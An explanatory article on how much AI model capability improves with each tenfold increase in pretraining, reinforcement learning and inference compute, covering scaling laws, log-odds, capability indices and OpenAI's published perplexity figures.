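# Capability gains per tenfold increase in pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute

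## What are the three kinds of compute, and how is a gain per tenfold measured?

Developers of large language models use computing power, or compute, in three ways. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and a training program adjusts it according to whether the attempts succeed. Inference is the running of the finished model, which takes more compute the longer the model reasons before it answers. When researchers plot test scores against each kind of compute, the score tends to rise by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase. The size of that gain and the cost of the next tenfold increase both depend on the kind of compute.

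Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers such as 0.37 and 12.5. Large training runs take 10²⁴ FLOPs or more, so it is easier to count in tenfolds, also called orders of magnitude. One tenfold is a factor of 10, two tenfolds are a factor of 100, and half a tenfold is a factor of about 3.

### From raw text to an answered question

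Olmo 3 Think 32B is a convenient model to follow through all three stages. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released it in late 2025 along with nearly everything used to make it. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post from the Olmo team, lists the released training data, code, training logs and copies of the model saved partway through training. The model has 32 billion parameters (the "32B" in its name), which are the adjustable numbers that training changes. That is small by the standards of late 2026, but larger models go through the same stages.

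Pretraining comes first. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones and average about four characters in English. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual next token would get a higher probability. Ai2 did this over 5.5 to 5.9 trillion tokens, according to *OLMo 3*, an entry in an online catalogue of models. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction, which comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP for the whole run. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions and may well follow an exam question with another question instead of an answer.

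Ai2 then trained the base model on worked answers and on pairs of better and worse replies, and after that with reinforcement learning (RL). An episode is one complete attempt at a task during RL. For example, the model receives a maths problem, writes out its reasoning and ends with an answer. A checking program compares the answer with the known solution and returns a reward, and the training program then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. RL uses compute both to generate the attempts and to adjust the parameters afterwards. The reasoning text is called the model's chain of thought. A reasoning model is one that has learned, largely through RL, to make good use of a long chain of thought. *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* describes the Think versions of Olmo 3, which are reasoning models, as writing long chains of thought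 before giving a final answer.

According to *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary*, training Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips and cost an estimated $2.75 million. Pretraining took about 47 of those days, and everything after it took 9. Ai2 later ran RL for three more weeks and released the result as Olmo 3.1. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, Olmo 3.1 scored 78.1% and Olmo 3 scored 72.5%.

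Inference begins when somebody types a question. The model produces its reply one token at a time, and each token takes a pass through all 32 billion parameters, or about 64 billion operations by the same rule of thumb. A direct reply of 500 tokens costs about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP, and a reply with a 10,000-token chain of thought costs twenty times as much. Either is tiny beside pretraining, whose compute would cover about 1.7 billion of the long replies. But a developer pays for pretraining and RL once, and for inference again at every question. (The episodes of RL also consist of the model running and writing text. They count as RL compute because their purpose is to change the model.)

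### Reading a chart with a logarithmic axis

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a known way of marking them, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it plotted o1's AIME scores against training compute in one panel and inference compute in another, both with a logarithmic horizontal axis. Charts like these are rare enough in science that Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) is largely a guide to reading them.

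On such an axis equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. Take some invented numbers: a model scores 40% with one unit of compute, 50% with 10 units, 60% with 100 and 70% with 1,000. The four points lie on a straight line. Yet the first gain of ten points cost 9 extra units, the next cost 90 and the one after that 900, each ten times more than the last. As a formula,

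score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute),

where *b* is the slope, the gain per tenfold, which here is ten points. A line of this kind is a log-linear curve, although some textbooks keep that name for charts with the logarithm on the vertical axis. The difference matters to the eye. Charts of Moore's law, the long rise in the number of transistors on a chip, have the logarithm on the vertical axis, and there a straight line makes explosive growth look modest. With the logarithm on the horizontal axis, a straight line makes an explosive cost look modest.

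An improvement from one model to the next can move the whole line on such a chart to the left, so that every score takes, say, a third of the compute it did. Or it can make the line steeper, so that each further gain needs a smaller multiplication of compute than before. Forethought rates the second kind of improvement well above the first. Its example is alpha-beta pruning, a method from older game-playing programs that halves the exponent in the compute needed to search for a move, which would double the slope on a chart like OpenAI's. Comparing single points reveals little. When OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1, its scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI were far above o1's, and many people focused on that difference, but o3 had also used far more compute on each puzzle. The chart has no point where the two models used equal compute. By Forethought's reading, o3's lower setting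 used over ten times the inference compute of o1's lowest, and its higher setting used over a thousand times as much.

Over a wide enough range of compute, the curve is S-shaped. It is flat at the bottom, nearly straight between scores of about 20% and 80%, and flat again at the top because a score cannot pass 100%. The slope in percentage points therefore depends on where along the curve it is measured.

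### Points and log-odds

Using log-odds removes much of that dependence. The log-odds of success are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the chance of success, *p*, divided by the chance of failure. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute takes one model from 50% to 75% on a benchmark, and another tenfold increase takes a stronger model from 90% to 96%.

| Step | Gain in points | Odds before and after | Gain in log-odds |
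|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 75% | 25 | 1 to 3 | 1.10 |
| 90% to 96% | 6 | 9 to 24 | 0.98 |

The second step is about a quarter the size of the first in percentage points, so a reader looking only at points would conclude that returns to compute had collapsed. The two steps are nearly the same size in log-odds, because each removed a similar share of the mistakes the model was making before it, half in the first step and 60% in the second.

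This choice rests on a model of test-taking. Psychologists who design exams often assume that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, applies the same assumption to language models and several maths benchmarks. The probability that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))), where *b* is here the question's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The log-odds of a correct answer are *a*(θ − *b*), so on any one question, equal gains in ability add equal amounts to the log-odds, whether the model started at 50% or 90%.

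Real benchmarks fit this less neatly because they mix easy questions with hard ones. Some have a floor, because a guess is sometimes right, and some have a ceiling below 100%. One coding benchmark had both, so before fitting, Epoch AI subtracted the guessing rate from each score and divided the result by the distance between floor and ceiling. Log-odds also exaggerate noise near the top of the scale. On a 30-question exam, a rise from 15 right answers to 16 adds 0.13 to the log-odds and a rise from 28 to 29 adds 0.73, though luck on a single question could account for either.

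Calculating a gain per tenfold also requires knowing how much the compute grew. Ai2's three extra weeks of RL added 5.6 points, or 0.30 in log-odds. To convert this into a gain per tenfold, we would need to know the ratio of Ai2's total RL compute after those weeks to its total before them.

### Three yardsticks

Scores on a single benchmark are comparable only between models that took the same test under the same conditions, and they give little information about models that are much too weak or much too strong for that test. A LessWrong post, *a benchmark is a sensor*, describes a trade-off in test design. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test separates models finely around that difficulty and hardly at all elsewhere. If the difficulties are spread out, the test covers a wider range, but its scores are noisier because there are few questions at each level. Benchmarks also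 stop being useful, typically within one to three years by the estimate in Epoch AI's *interpreting eci*, so no single test covers the whole history a forecaster would want.

Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures a base model's error in predicting text that it did not see in training. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and one that always gave it a quarter would score 1.39. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes the test data as a fixed set of held-out data from OpenAI's codebase.

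Log-perplexity compares base models on the same text, but it can't be compared across laboratories and doesn't measure changes made after pretraining. Laboratories use different text and split it into tokens differently, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that both change the number. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the average error per token rises even if the model is no worse. Log-perplexity misses later gains by definition, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states for RL, and those gains can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904 (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the third yardstick, a capability index.

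A capability index merges many benchmarks into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. Where several models have taken the same two benchmarks, their results show which is harder, and a chain of such comparisons places old and new models on one scale even if they share no test. The index's absolute values and ratios have no meaning. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which doesn't imply that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Differences are meaningful, and a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* disputes this because the equal intervals come from the assumptions of the statistical model, much as they do with IQ. The objection seems right, but it weakens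 claims about how fast AI is improving in some absolute sense more than it weakens comparisons of slopes on the same index.

Log-perplexity and the ECI score can diverge over time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, fitted a line to 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose base models had the same log-perplexity, the ECI score still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best public-weight models overall. So about half of the progress on the index would not have shown up in log-perplexity.

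### Why forecasts depend on the slopes

Many forecasts of AI progress start from an estimate of how much compute developers will use in a few years, then infer the capability that should result. Suppose a forecaster expects a developer to multiply its pretraining compute by ten and its RL compute by a thousand. That adds up to four tenfold increases, but the sum is valid only if a tenfold increase in RL compute improves capability as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If it improves capability a third as much, the developer has gained the equivalent of two tenfold increases in pretraining, and a forecast based on four is far too high. The same problem arises when converting all the compute to effective compute, the amount that an older method would have needed for the same result.

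Past trends do not settle the exchange rate. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures of capability, and that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models. But heavier use of RL, longer chains of thought and larger inference budgets all arrived within the same few months, so the trends alone cannot show how much each contributed, which affects the outlook. A LessWrong comment, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, suggests that part of the speed-up came from RL compute catching up with pretraining compute. If the catching-up ended soon, the comment argues, it would have been a one-time effect that moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

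The philosopher Toby Ord has made the most specific claim about the slopes. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an October 2025 essay, he writes that RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference to produce the same gain, and about three times as many as pretraining, though he calls the comparison with pretraining an educated guess. He read the RL slope off two OpenAI charts of AIME scores, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the first.

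## What does ten times more pretraining compute buy?

Ord's comparison requires an estimate of how much each tenfold increase in pretraining compute improves a model. Researchers have measured the returns to pretraining for longer than those to the other stages, but mostly in loss, while forecasters usually want to know about abilities. In controlled experiments, compute predicts loss quite accurately. Loss predicts test scores much less accurately, and developers keep the compute used for the largest models secret.

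### The scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and plotted the loss of each. (Kaplan later co-founded Anthropic and wrote its 2026 article on loss as a measure.) Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reduced the results to a power law:

loss = *k* × *C*^(−0.05),

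where *C* is the compute and *k* is a constant. Since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, each tenfold increase in compute takes about 11% off the loss. A model with a loss of 3.0 would go to 2.67, and another tenfold would bring it to 2.38.

The law holds only if the developer divides the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text. The advice in 2020 was to spend most of it on model size. But in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that parameters and tokens should grow in the same proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outscored DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used about the same compute but had four times as many parameters and was trained on about a fifth as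 much text.

Their formula for the loss is

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is a floor. Text is never fully predictable, so on this formula no amount of compute gets the loss any lower. The two fractions are the penalties for having too small a model and for having read too little text. At 20 tokens per parameter, and with six operations per parameter for each token, the formula gives these values:

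| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Fall for the last tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 29 billion | 0.58 trillion | 2.01 | |
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.92 | 0.094 |
| 10²⁵ | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.85 | 0.066 |
| 10²⁶ | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 1.80 | 0.047 |

Increasing pretraining compute from 10²⁴ FLOP, about what Olmo 3 used, to 10²⁵ lowers the loss by only 0.066, or 3.5%. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the true next token rises from 14.7% to 15.7%.

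Each drop in loss in the table is about 0.7 times the previous one, because a tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the loss above the floor. The 2020 law has no floor and predicts an 11% drop in total loss for every tenfold increase. The two are hard to tell apart at small scales, since the 2022 formula also predicts a drop of about 10% between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP. Their predictions diverge only at the scales used now, where the floor makes up most of the loss.

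Developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 was trained on about 180, and Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put frontier models at up to 100 times past the Chinchilla optimum. Developers do this because a small model trained on more text takes less compute to run, both for customers and during RL, than a bigger model with the same loss. But adding text doesn't reduce the size penalty, which stays at 0.076 for a model of 91 billion parameters, so each further tenfold increase in compute spent entirely on text lowers the loss by less.

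### From loss to test scores

A multiple-choice score is calculated from the same kind of probabilities as the loss, but in several more steps. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced those steps in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Each family included models of different sizes or copies saved partway through training. For every question, they measured how closely a model's performance tracked its pretraining compute.

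On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that only the listed answers counted cut that share to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Results on the other benchmarks were much the same.

Rescaling makes the score harder to predict because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.10 and the most tempting wrong option 0.08, and a larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 2.30 to 1.61, but the larger model now picks the wrong option. Forecasting the score would therefore also require predicting the probability the model gives each wrong answer.

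When a task has many steps, a smooth improvement on each step can look like a sudden jump on the benchmark. If a problem takes ten steps and a model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, it solves the whole problem 35% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. On a hundred-step problem, going from 90% to 95% per step would leave the score near zero.

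Scores on whole benchmarks are more predictable than results on single questions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a 2025 Apple study by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, found that a simple power law in the training budget describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, provided the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. I see no conflict with Schaeffer's result, since much of the noise on individual questions cancels out over a test. But researchers have to fit the power law to scores on each benchmark, because they can't derive it from the loss curve.

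A capable model can also have a terrible loss for a trivial reason. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. One Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, yet the model could still be extremely capable. In ordinary use the measure is much more informative, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But no one, at least in public, could use it to predict which abilities would appear at which loss. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that no one on Earth had predicted that.

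### From GPT-2 to GPT-4.5

The other way to measure the effect of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute is to compare models that people have used. A common but rough rule of thumb is that each GPT generation up to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before, or two tenfold increases. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI never disclosed the figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates cluster around 2 × 10²⁵, about 65 times as much.

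By the same convention, half a version number stands for a tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 around the top tenth. If GPT-4 used ten times the compute of GPT-3.5, that is a very large gain for one tenfold increase, although GPT-4 also had better data and methods.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model so far, was the next half-step. OpenAI had trained it without the long RL on reasoning that produced o1, so it is the closest thing to a public test of scale alone. These are OpenAI's launch figures, with the gains also in log-odds:

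| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 17.8 | 0.77 |
| AIME 2024 (contest maths) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 27.4 | 1.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 7.3 | 0.32 |

In log-odds, the gain on the maths contest is more than five times the gain on software, so the slope for pretraining differs across benchmarks, even between the same two models. GPT-4.5 scores 137 on Anthropic's capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's article. That is ten points above GPT-4o and twelve below o3. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are twenty points apart on Epoch AI's version of the index.

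Ten index points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute is about the best single estimate available, but it is weak. OpenAI did not disclose the compute used for GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, and GPT-4o is a different model from GPT-4, so the true compute ratio could be well above or below ten. GPT-4.5 also benefited from better methods.

People at the time mostly saw GPT-4.5 as a disappointment. It cost developers thirty times as much per input token as GPT-4o, and small reasoning models easily beat it at maths. It also came out after months of talk that pretraining had stalled. In late 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting less than they had hoped from bigger runs, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on.

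### OpenAI's loss figures

Outsiders could not check the claim of a stall against the laboratories' own measurements until November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), from overfeed.news, gives the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. For GPT-4.5, oaoage gives about 0.876.

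Converted to probabilities, these losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the true next token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 40%, GPT-4.5 42%, and the mathematical model 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, which correspond to a probability of about one half.

These losses are much lower than the 1.8 to 2.0 in the scaling-law table because they were measured on OpenAI's own held-out code, which is repetitive and follows strict rules, while the table's text was a broad mix. For the same reason, nobody can estimate OpenAI's compute by placing its losses on the 2022 curve. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in reply, can be compared with OpenAI's only in slope, according to oaoage.

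Under the half-version convention, the tenfold increase in compute from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, and the one from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 lowered it by about 0.034. The second fall is less than half the first, a steeper decline than the factor of 0.7 in the 2022 formula. I would not put much weight on this comparison, because OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for it. If it doesn't, the chart would understate progress after GPT-4.

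OpenAI's pretraining loss stalled for a long time. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, with improvement resuming at GPT-5.3 and a huge leap by GPT-6.2. During the stall, almost all of OpenAI's progress came from later training and from reasoning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same chart as proof that pretraining never hit a wall and had merely become boring while attention went to RL.

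The two readings conflict less than their titles suggest. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4, so a bigger run still worked when OpenAI tried one. For most of those three years OpenAI released other models, and GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had nearly the same loss. The flat stretch reflects what OpenAI chose, or managed, to train, so it is poor evidence that more compute had stopped helping. The fall to 0.76 rules out the strong version of that claim. Sutskever's point about the supply of text is still unresolved. Patel and Han have no particular reason to expect a shortage, but they call the question of whether synthetic data can extend that supply crucial, because better data improved pretraining efficiency more than better model designs did between 2019 and 2025.

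### The bend in early 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's series two days after it came out. Cotra and Denain plotted each model's loss against its date and fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model that OpenAI had included in its chart.

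The ratio of seven depends heavily on the period the earlier line covers. A fall of 0.022 a year from late 2022 to early 2026 totals about 0.07, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. The slow line therefore averages a drop and a long plateau, and OpenAI's loss never fell steadily at that rate. The change would look even larger compared with the plateau alone, and much smaller compared with the earlier drop.

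More compute, better methods, a change in the training data or a measurement error could each change the slope of a trend like this one. AI systems may also be speeding up the research. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. This forecast is about future progress and does not explain the trend so far.

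The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a plainer explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved its problems all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a base model internally named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from around March 2026, almost exactly at METR's breakpoint. gw guesses that the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later. Very large runs take perhaps three or four months, so there was time to train it from scratch on the chips that had accumulated in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but treats it as the default hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out.

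It fits the totals quite well. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or a little under 0.06 a year. A laboratory that kept that pace throughout would have reached the same loss with no bend. The two accounts lead to different predictions from here. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, and at 0.06 a year it would take about twelve. The internal model on OpenAI's chart, which Mowshowitz puts a further gap below GPT-6.2, is weak evidence that the faster pace is continuing, though gw's backlog of chips could also explain it.

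Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks this unlikely but possible because OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. Ord also points out that the test text is code, and that developers have been training recent models on more code. This extra training makes a model better at predicting code without making it any better at chemistry. Raschka also expects some of the gains to come from working out how much code to include in the training data.

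Ivanov looked for this effect in 19 open models, using three mixes of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous) written after the models' training data ended. The models' losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, and the choice of mix barely changed the estimate of how fast models improve at a fixed loss. This is decent evidence that code is a fair stand-in for text in general. It is weaker support for OpenAI's chart, which relies on a small sample of one company's code, because the correlations were sometimes weaker on individual datasets. Patel and Han faced the same difficulty when they trained small models on text collections from different years. Because the training data varied, they compared benchmark scores instead of loss on a fixed test set.

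I think the improvement is real, though its size is uncertain. A shift towards code could exaggerate the bend, but GPT-6.2 is also far ahead on tests unrelated to OpenAI's codebase. A backlog explains the timing without any new source of speed.

### Why dates do not give a slope

Even a perfect loss series would not answer the question at the head of this section, because its horizontal axis is time. A year of progress mixes two things, more physical compute and better use of it:

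fall in loss per year = slope × (tenfolds of compute + tenfolds of efficiency).

Suppose the loss falls by 0.156 in a year. If compute grew tenfold and efficiency didn't change, the slope is 0.156 per tenfold increase in effective compute (compute times efficiency). If both grew tenfold, the slope is 0.078. If compute only doubled, which is 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, and efficiency rose fivefold, the slope is again 0.156, but the extra compute accounts for only 0.047 of the fall. The fall in loss alone can't determine the slope, the growth in compute and the growth in efficiency. The dates are also a little arbitrary. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so a chart by release date places it seven months after its training ended.

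At the rough slopes from the GPT series, 0.034 to 0.08 per tenfold increase in compute, the 2026 fall of 0.156 would have required two to four and a half tenfold increases in a single year. No developer multiplies its physical compute by a hundred or more in a year. Unless the slope has become much steeper, most of the fall must have come from efficiency, stored-up improvements or the data mix.

Anthropic's Kaplan states that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. That ceiling is about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, which was trained in 2022. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability, but calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Outsiders who used estimated compute to calculate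 the capability gain per tenfold increase would have overstated the compute used for the Claude models, and so understated the gain from pretraining.

On the day OpenAI's figures came out, Raschka asked for the same plot with training FLOPs instead of time on the horizontal axis. Anthropic's curve, which appeared twelve days later, also has time on that axis.

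## How much does longer reasoning raise scores?

Returns to inference compute are easier to measure than returns to pretraining, because anyone with access to a reasoning model can run the same model on the same questions with small and large token budgets. Several groups outside the laboratories have plotted scores against token budget in this way. On mathematics and programming, ten times more reasoning has typically added between 20 and 30 points.

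### What the extra tokens do

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. If it has to answer a hard question immediately, all the work must fit into the few tokens of the answer. A chain of thought removes that limit because every extra token adds calculation. The text also serves as working memory, since the model reads everything it has already written when it produces the next token.

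A reasoning model asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 6 or 15 might add the 166 multiples of 6 to the 66 multiples of 15, then subtract the numbers it counted twice. It might mistakenly take those to be the 11 multiples of 90 (6 × 15) and get 221. With a small token budget, it would give that answer. With more tokens, it can test the method on the numbers up to 30, where the method predicts seven but the list (6, 12, 15, 18, 24, 30) has six. It can then subtract the 33 multiples of 30 instead, which gives 166 + 66 − 33 = 199. It can also check this answer by counting in blocks of 30. Each block contains six such numbers, so the 33 blocks up to 990 contain 198, and 996 makes 199.

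Checking helps because errors compound. A model with 90% accuracy per step solves the ten-step problem 35% of the time. If one round of checking corrects half the errors, that rises to 60%. A second round that corrects half of the remaining errors raises it to 78%, and a third raises it to 88%. Each round takes about the same amount of compute, but the gains shrink from 25 points to 18 to 11. Real gains probably shrink faster, because a model that has misunderstood a question is likely to misunderstand it again when it checks.

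Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how errors build up in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill reasoning models, which come in several sizes, using four kinds of arithmetic and algorithmic problem of adjustable size. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the problems grew, as expected if every extra step carries the same risk of a fatal error. Output length grew as a power of problem size. Larger models could solve larger problems, with diminishing gains, but they didn't use fewer tokens.

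Newer commercial models use fewer tokens to reach the same result. Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 used 76% fewer tokens than a Sonnet model to reach the same outcome, and quotes a statement that smarter models need less backtracking and redundant exploration. The vendor seems to have chosen favourable cases, but the figure still suggests that a developer's training choices affect token use more than model size does.

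The link between problem size and output length also makes the benefit of longer reasoning hard to measure. Models write more on harder problems and fail more often on them, so the longest answers in a single run are often wrong. A useful curve compares scores on the same questions at different reasoning budgets.

### The curves from o1 to GPT-5

The best-known curve is the inference panel of OpenAI's o1 chart, where o1's accuracy on AIME climbs from roughly 20% to 80%. The axis had no numbers. Ord's paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* points to a version from 2025 with a relative scale, which confirms that the panel covers a factor of 100. That is 30 points per tenfold. (The training panel beside it rises half as steeply.)

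In log-odds the slope is about 1.4 per tenfold, which means that each tenfold multiplies the odds of a right answer by four. The odds are 1 to 4 at a score of 20%, even at 50%, and 4 to 1 at 80%. As a formula,

odds of success = *k* × (inference compute)^0.6,

where *k* depends on the model and the test. Doubling the compute multiplies the odds by about 1.5, which takes a score of 50% to 60%. The two ways of stating the slope barely differ between 20% and 80%, but they part above that. Another tenfold would bring the score to 94% by the formula, while a straight line in points would run to an impossible 110%.

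Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, gave much the same result. Epoch AI tested it on a mock AIME with several limits on the length of its thinking, and the longer settings made its output 10 to 20 times as long. When Ord plotted those scores against tokens, they lay close to a line that rises from 20% to 80% as the number of tokens increases 100-fold. This agreement adds some support, since a different laboratory built the model and an outside institute ran the test.

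Ord also drew that reference line on the ARC Prize's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-1, the puzzle benchmark on which o3 had done well. Many of OpenAI's models appear there at more than one effort setting, and their plotted points run roughly parallel to the line. This comparison is by eye, so it is too imprecise to distinguish a gain of 30 points per tenfold increase from, say, 25.

Other curves are shallower. According to Ord, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 28 points on the hardest level of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, from chains of thought up to 30 times as long, or about 19 points per tenfold. He notes that some combinations of model, method and benchmark level off below 80% or have a different slope, often a worse one. So the figure of 30 points per tenfold applies to problems that suit longer reasoning, and the average over all tests must be lower.

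Successive OpenAI models needed fewer tokens to reach the same score, but their scores rose no faster with each tenfold increase in tokens. By Ord's measurements, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1, and GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and on SWE-bench. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of three is about half of a factor of ten, so at o1's slope it adds about 15 points for the same number of tokens.

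Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts across its collection of benchmarks. Reasoning models scored more than 5 points higher on most of the tests, but showed essentially no gain on about 10%. Two tests with little gain were GeoBench, where the model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative fiction. One explanation is that fiction is hard to mark right or wrong, which makes it hard to train on, and that GeoBench depends on reading images. Neither factor always prevents gains, because reasoning models also did better on some image tests and on one test of open-ended answers.

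### Straight lines and brute force

Ord had warned about such charts in his log-x essay, which Forethought published in January 2025, because their straight lines hide an exponential rise in compute. On the o1 slope, each nine-point gain requires doubling the compute per question. Computer scientists often treat exponentially rising resource use as a sign that a problem is intractable or that the method for solving it is poor.

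Running an ordinary model many times on each problem and keeping any answer that a checker accepts can also raise the score by equal amounts for each tenfold increase in compute. A problem that the model solves once in ten tries needs about ten attempts, and one that it solves once in a hundred needs about a hundred. If a benchmark has equal numbers of problems at each of these levels, each tenfold increase in attempts solves another equal share. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested this method with up to thousands of attempts per problem. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts, its scores rose in nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80%.

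So the shape of o1's line was no evidence that o1 reasoned better than brute force. Ord guessed that it did, because it took so long to develop, but OpenAI's data were not enough to confirm this or to measure the advantage. He asked laboratories to plot a brute-force curve and a human curve beside their own.

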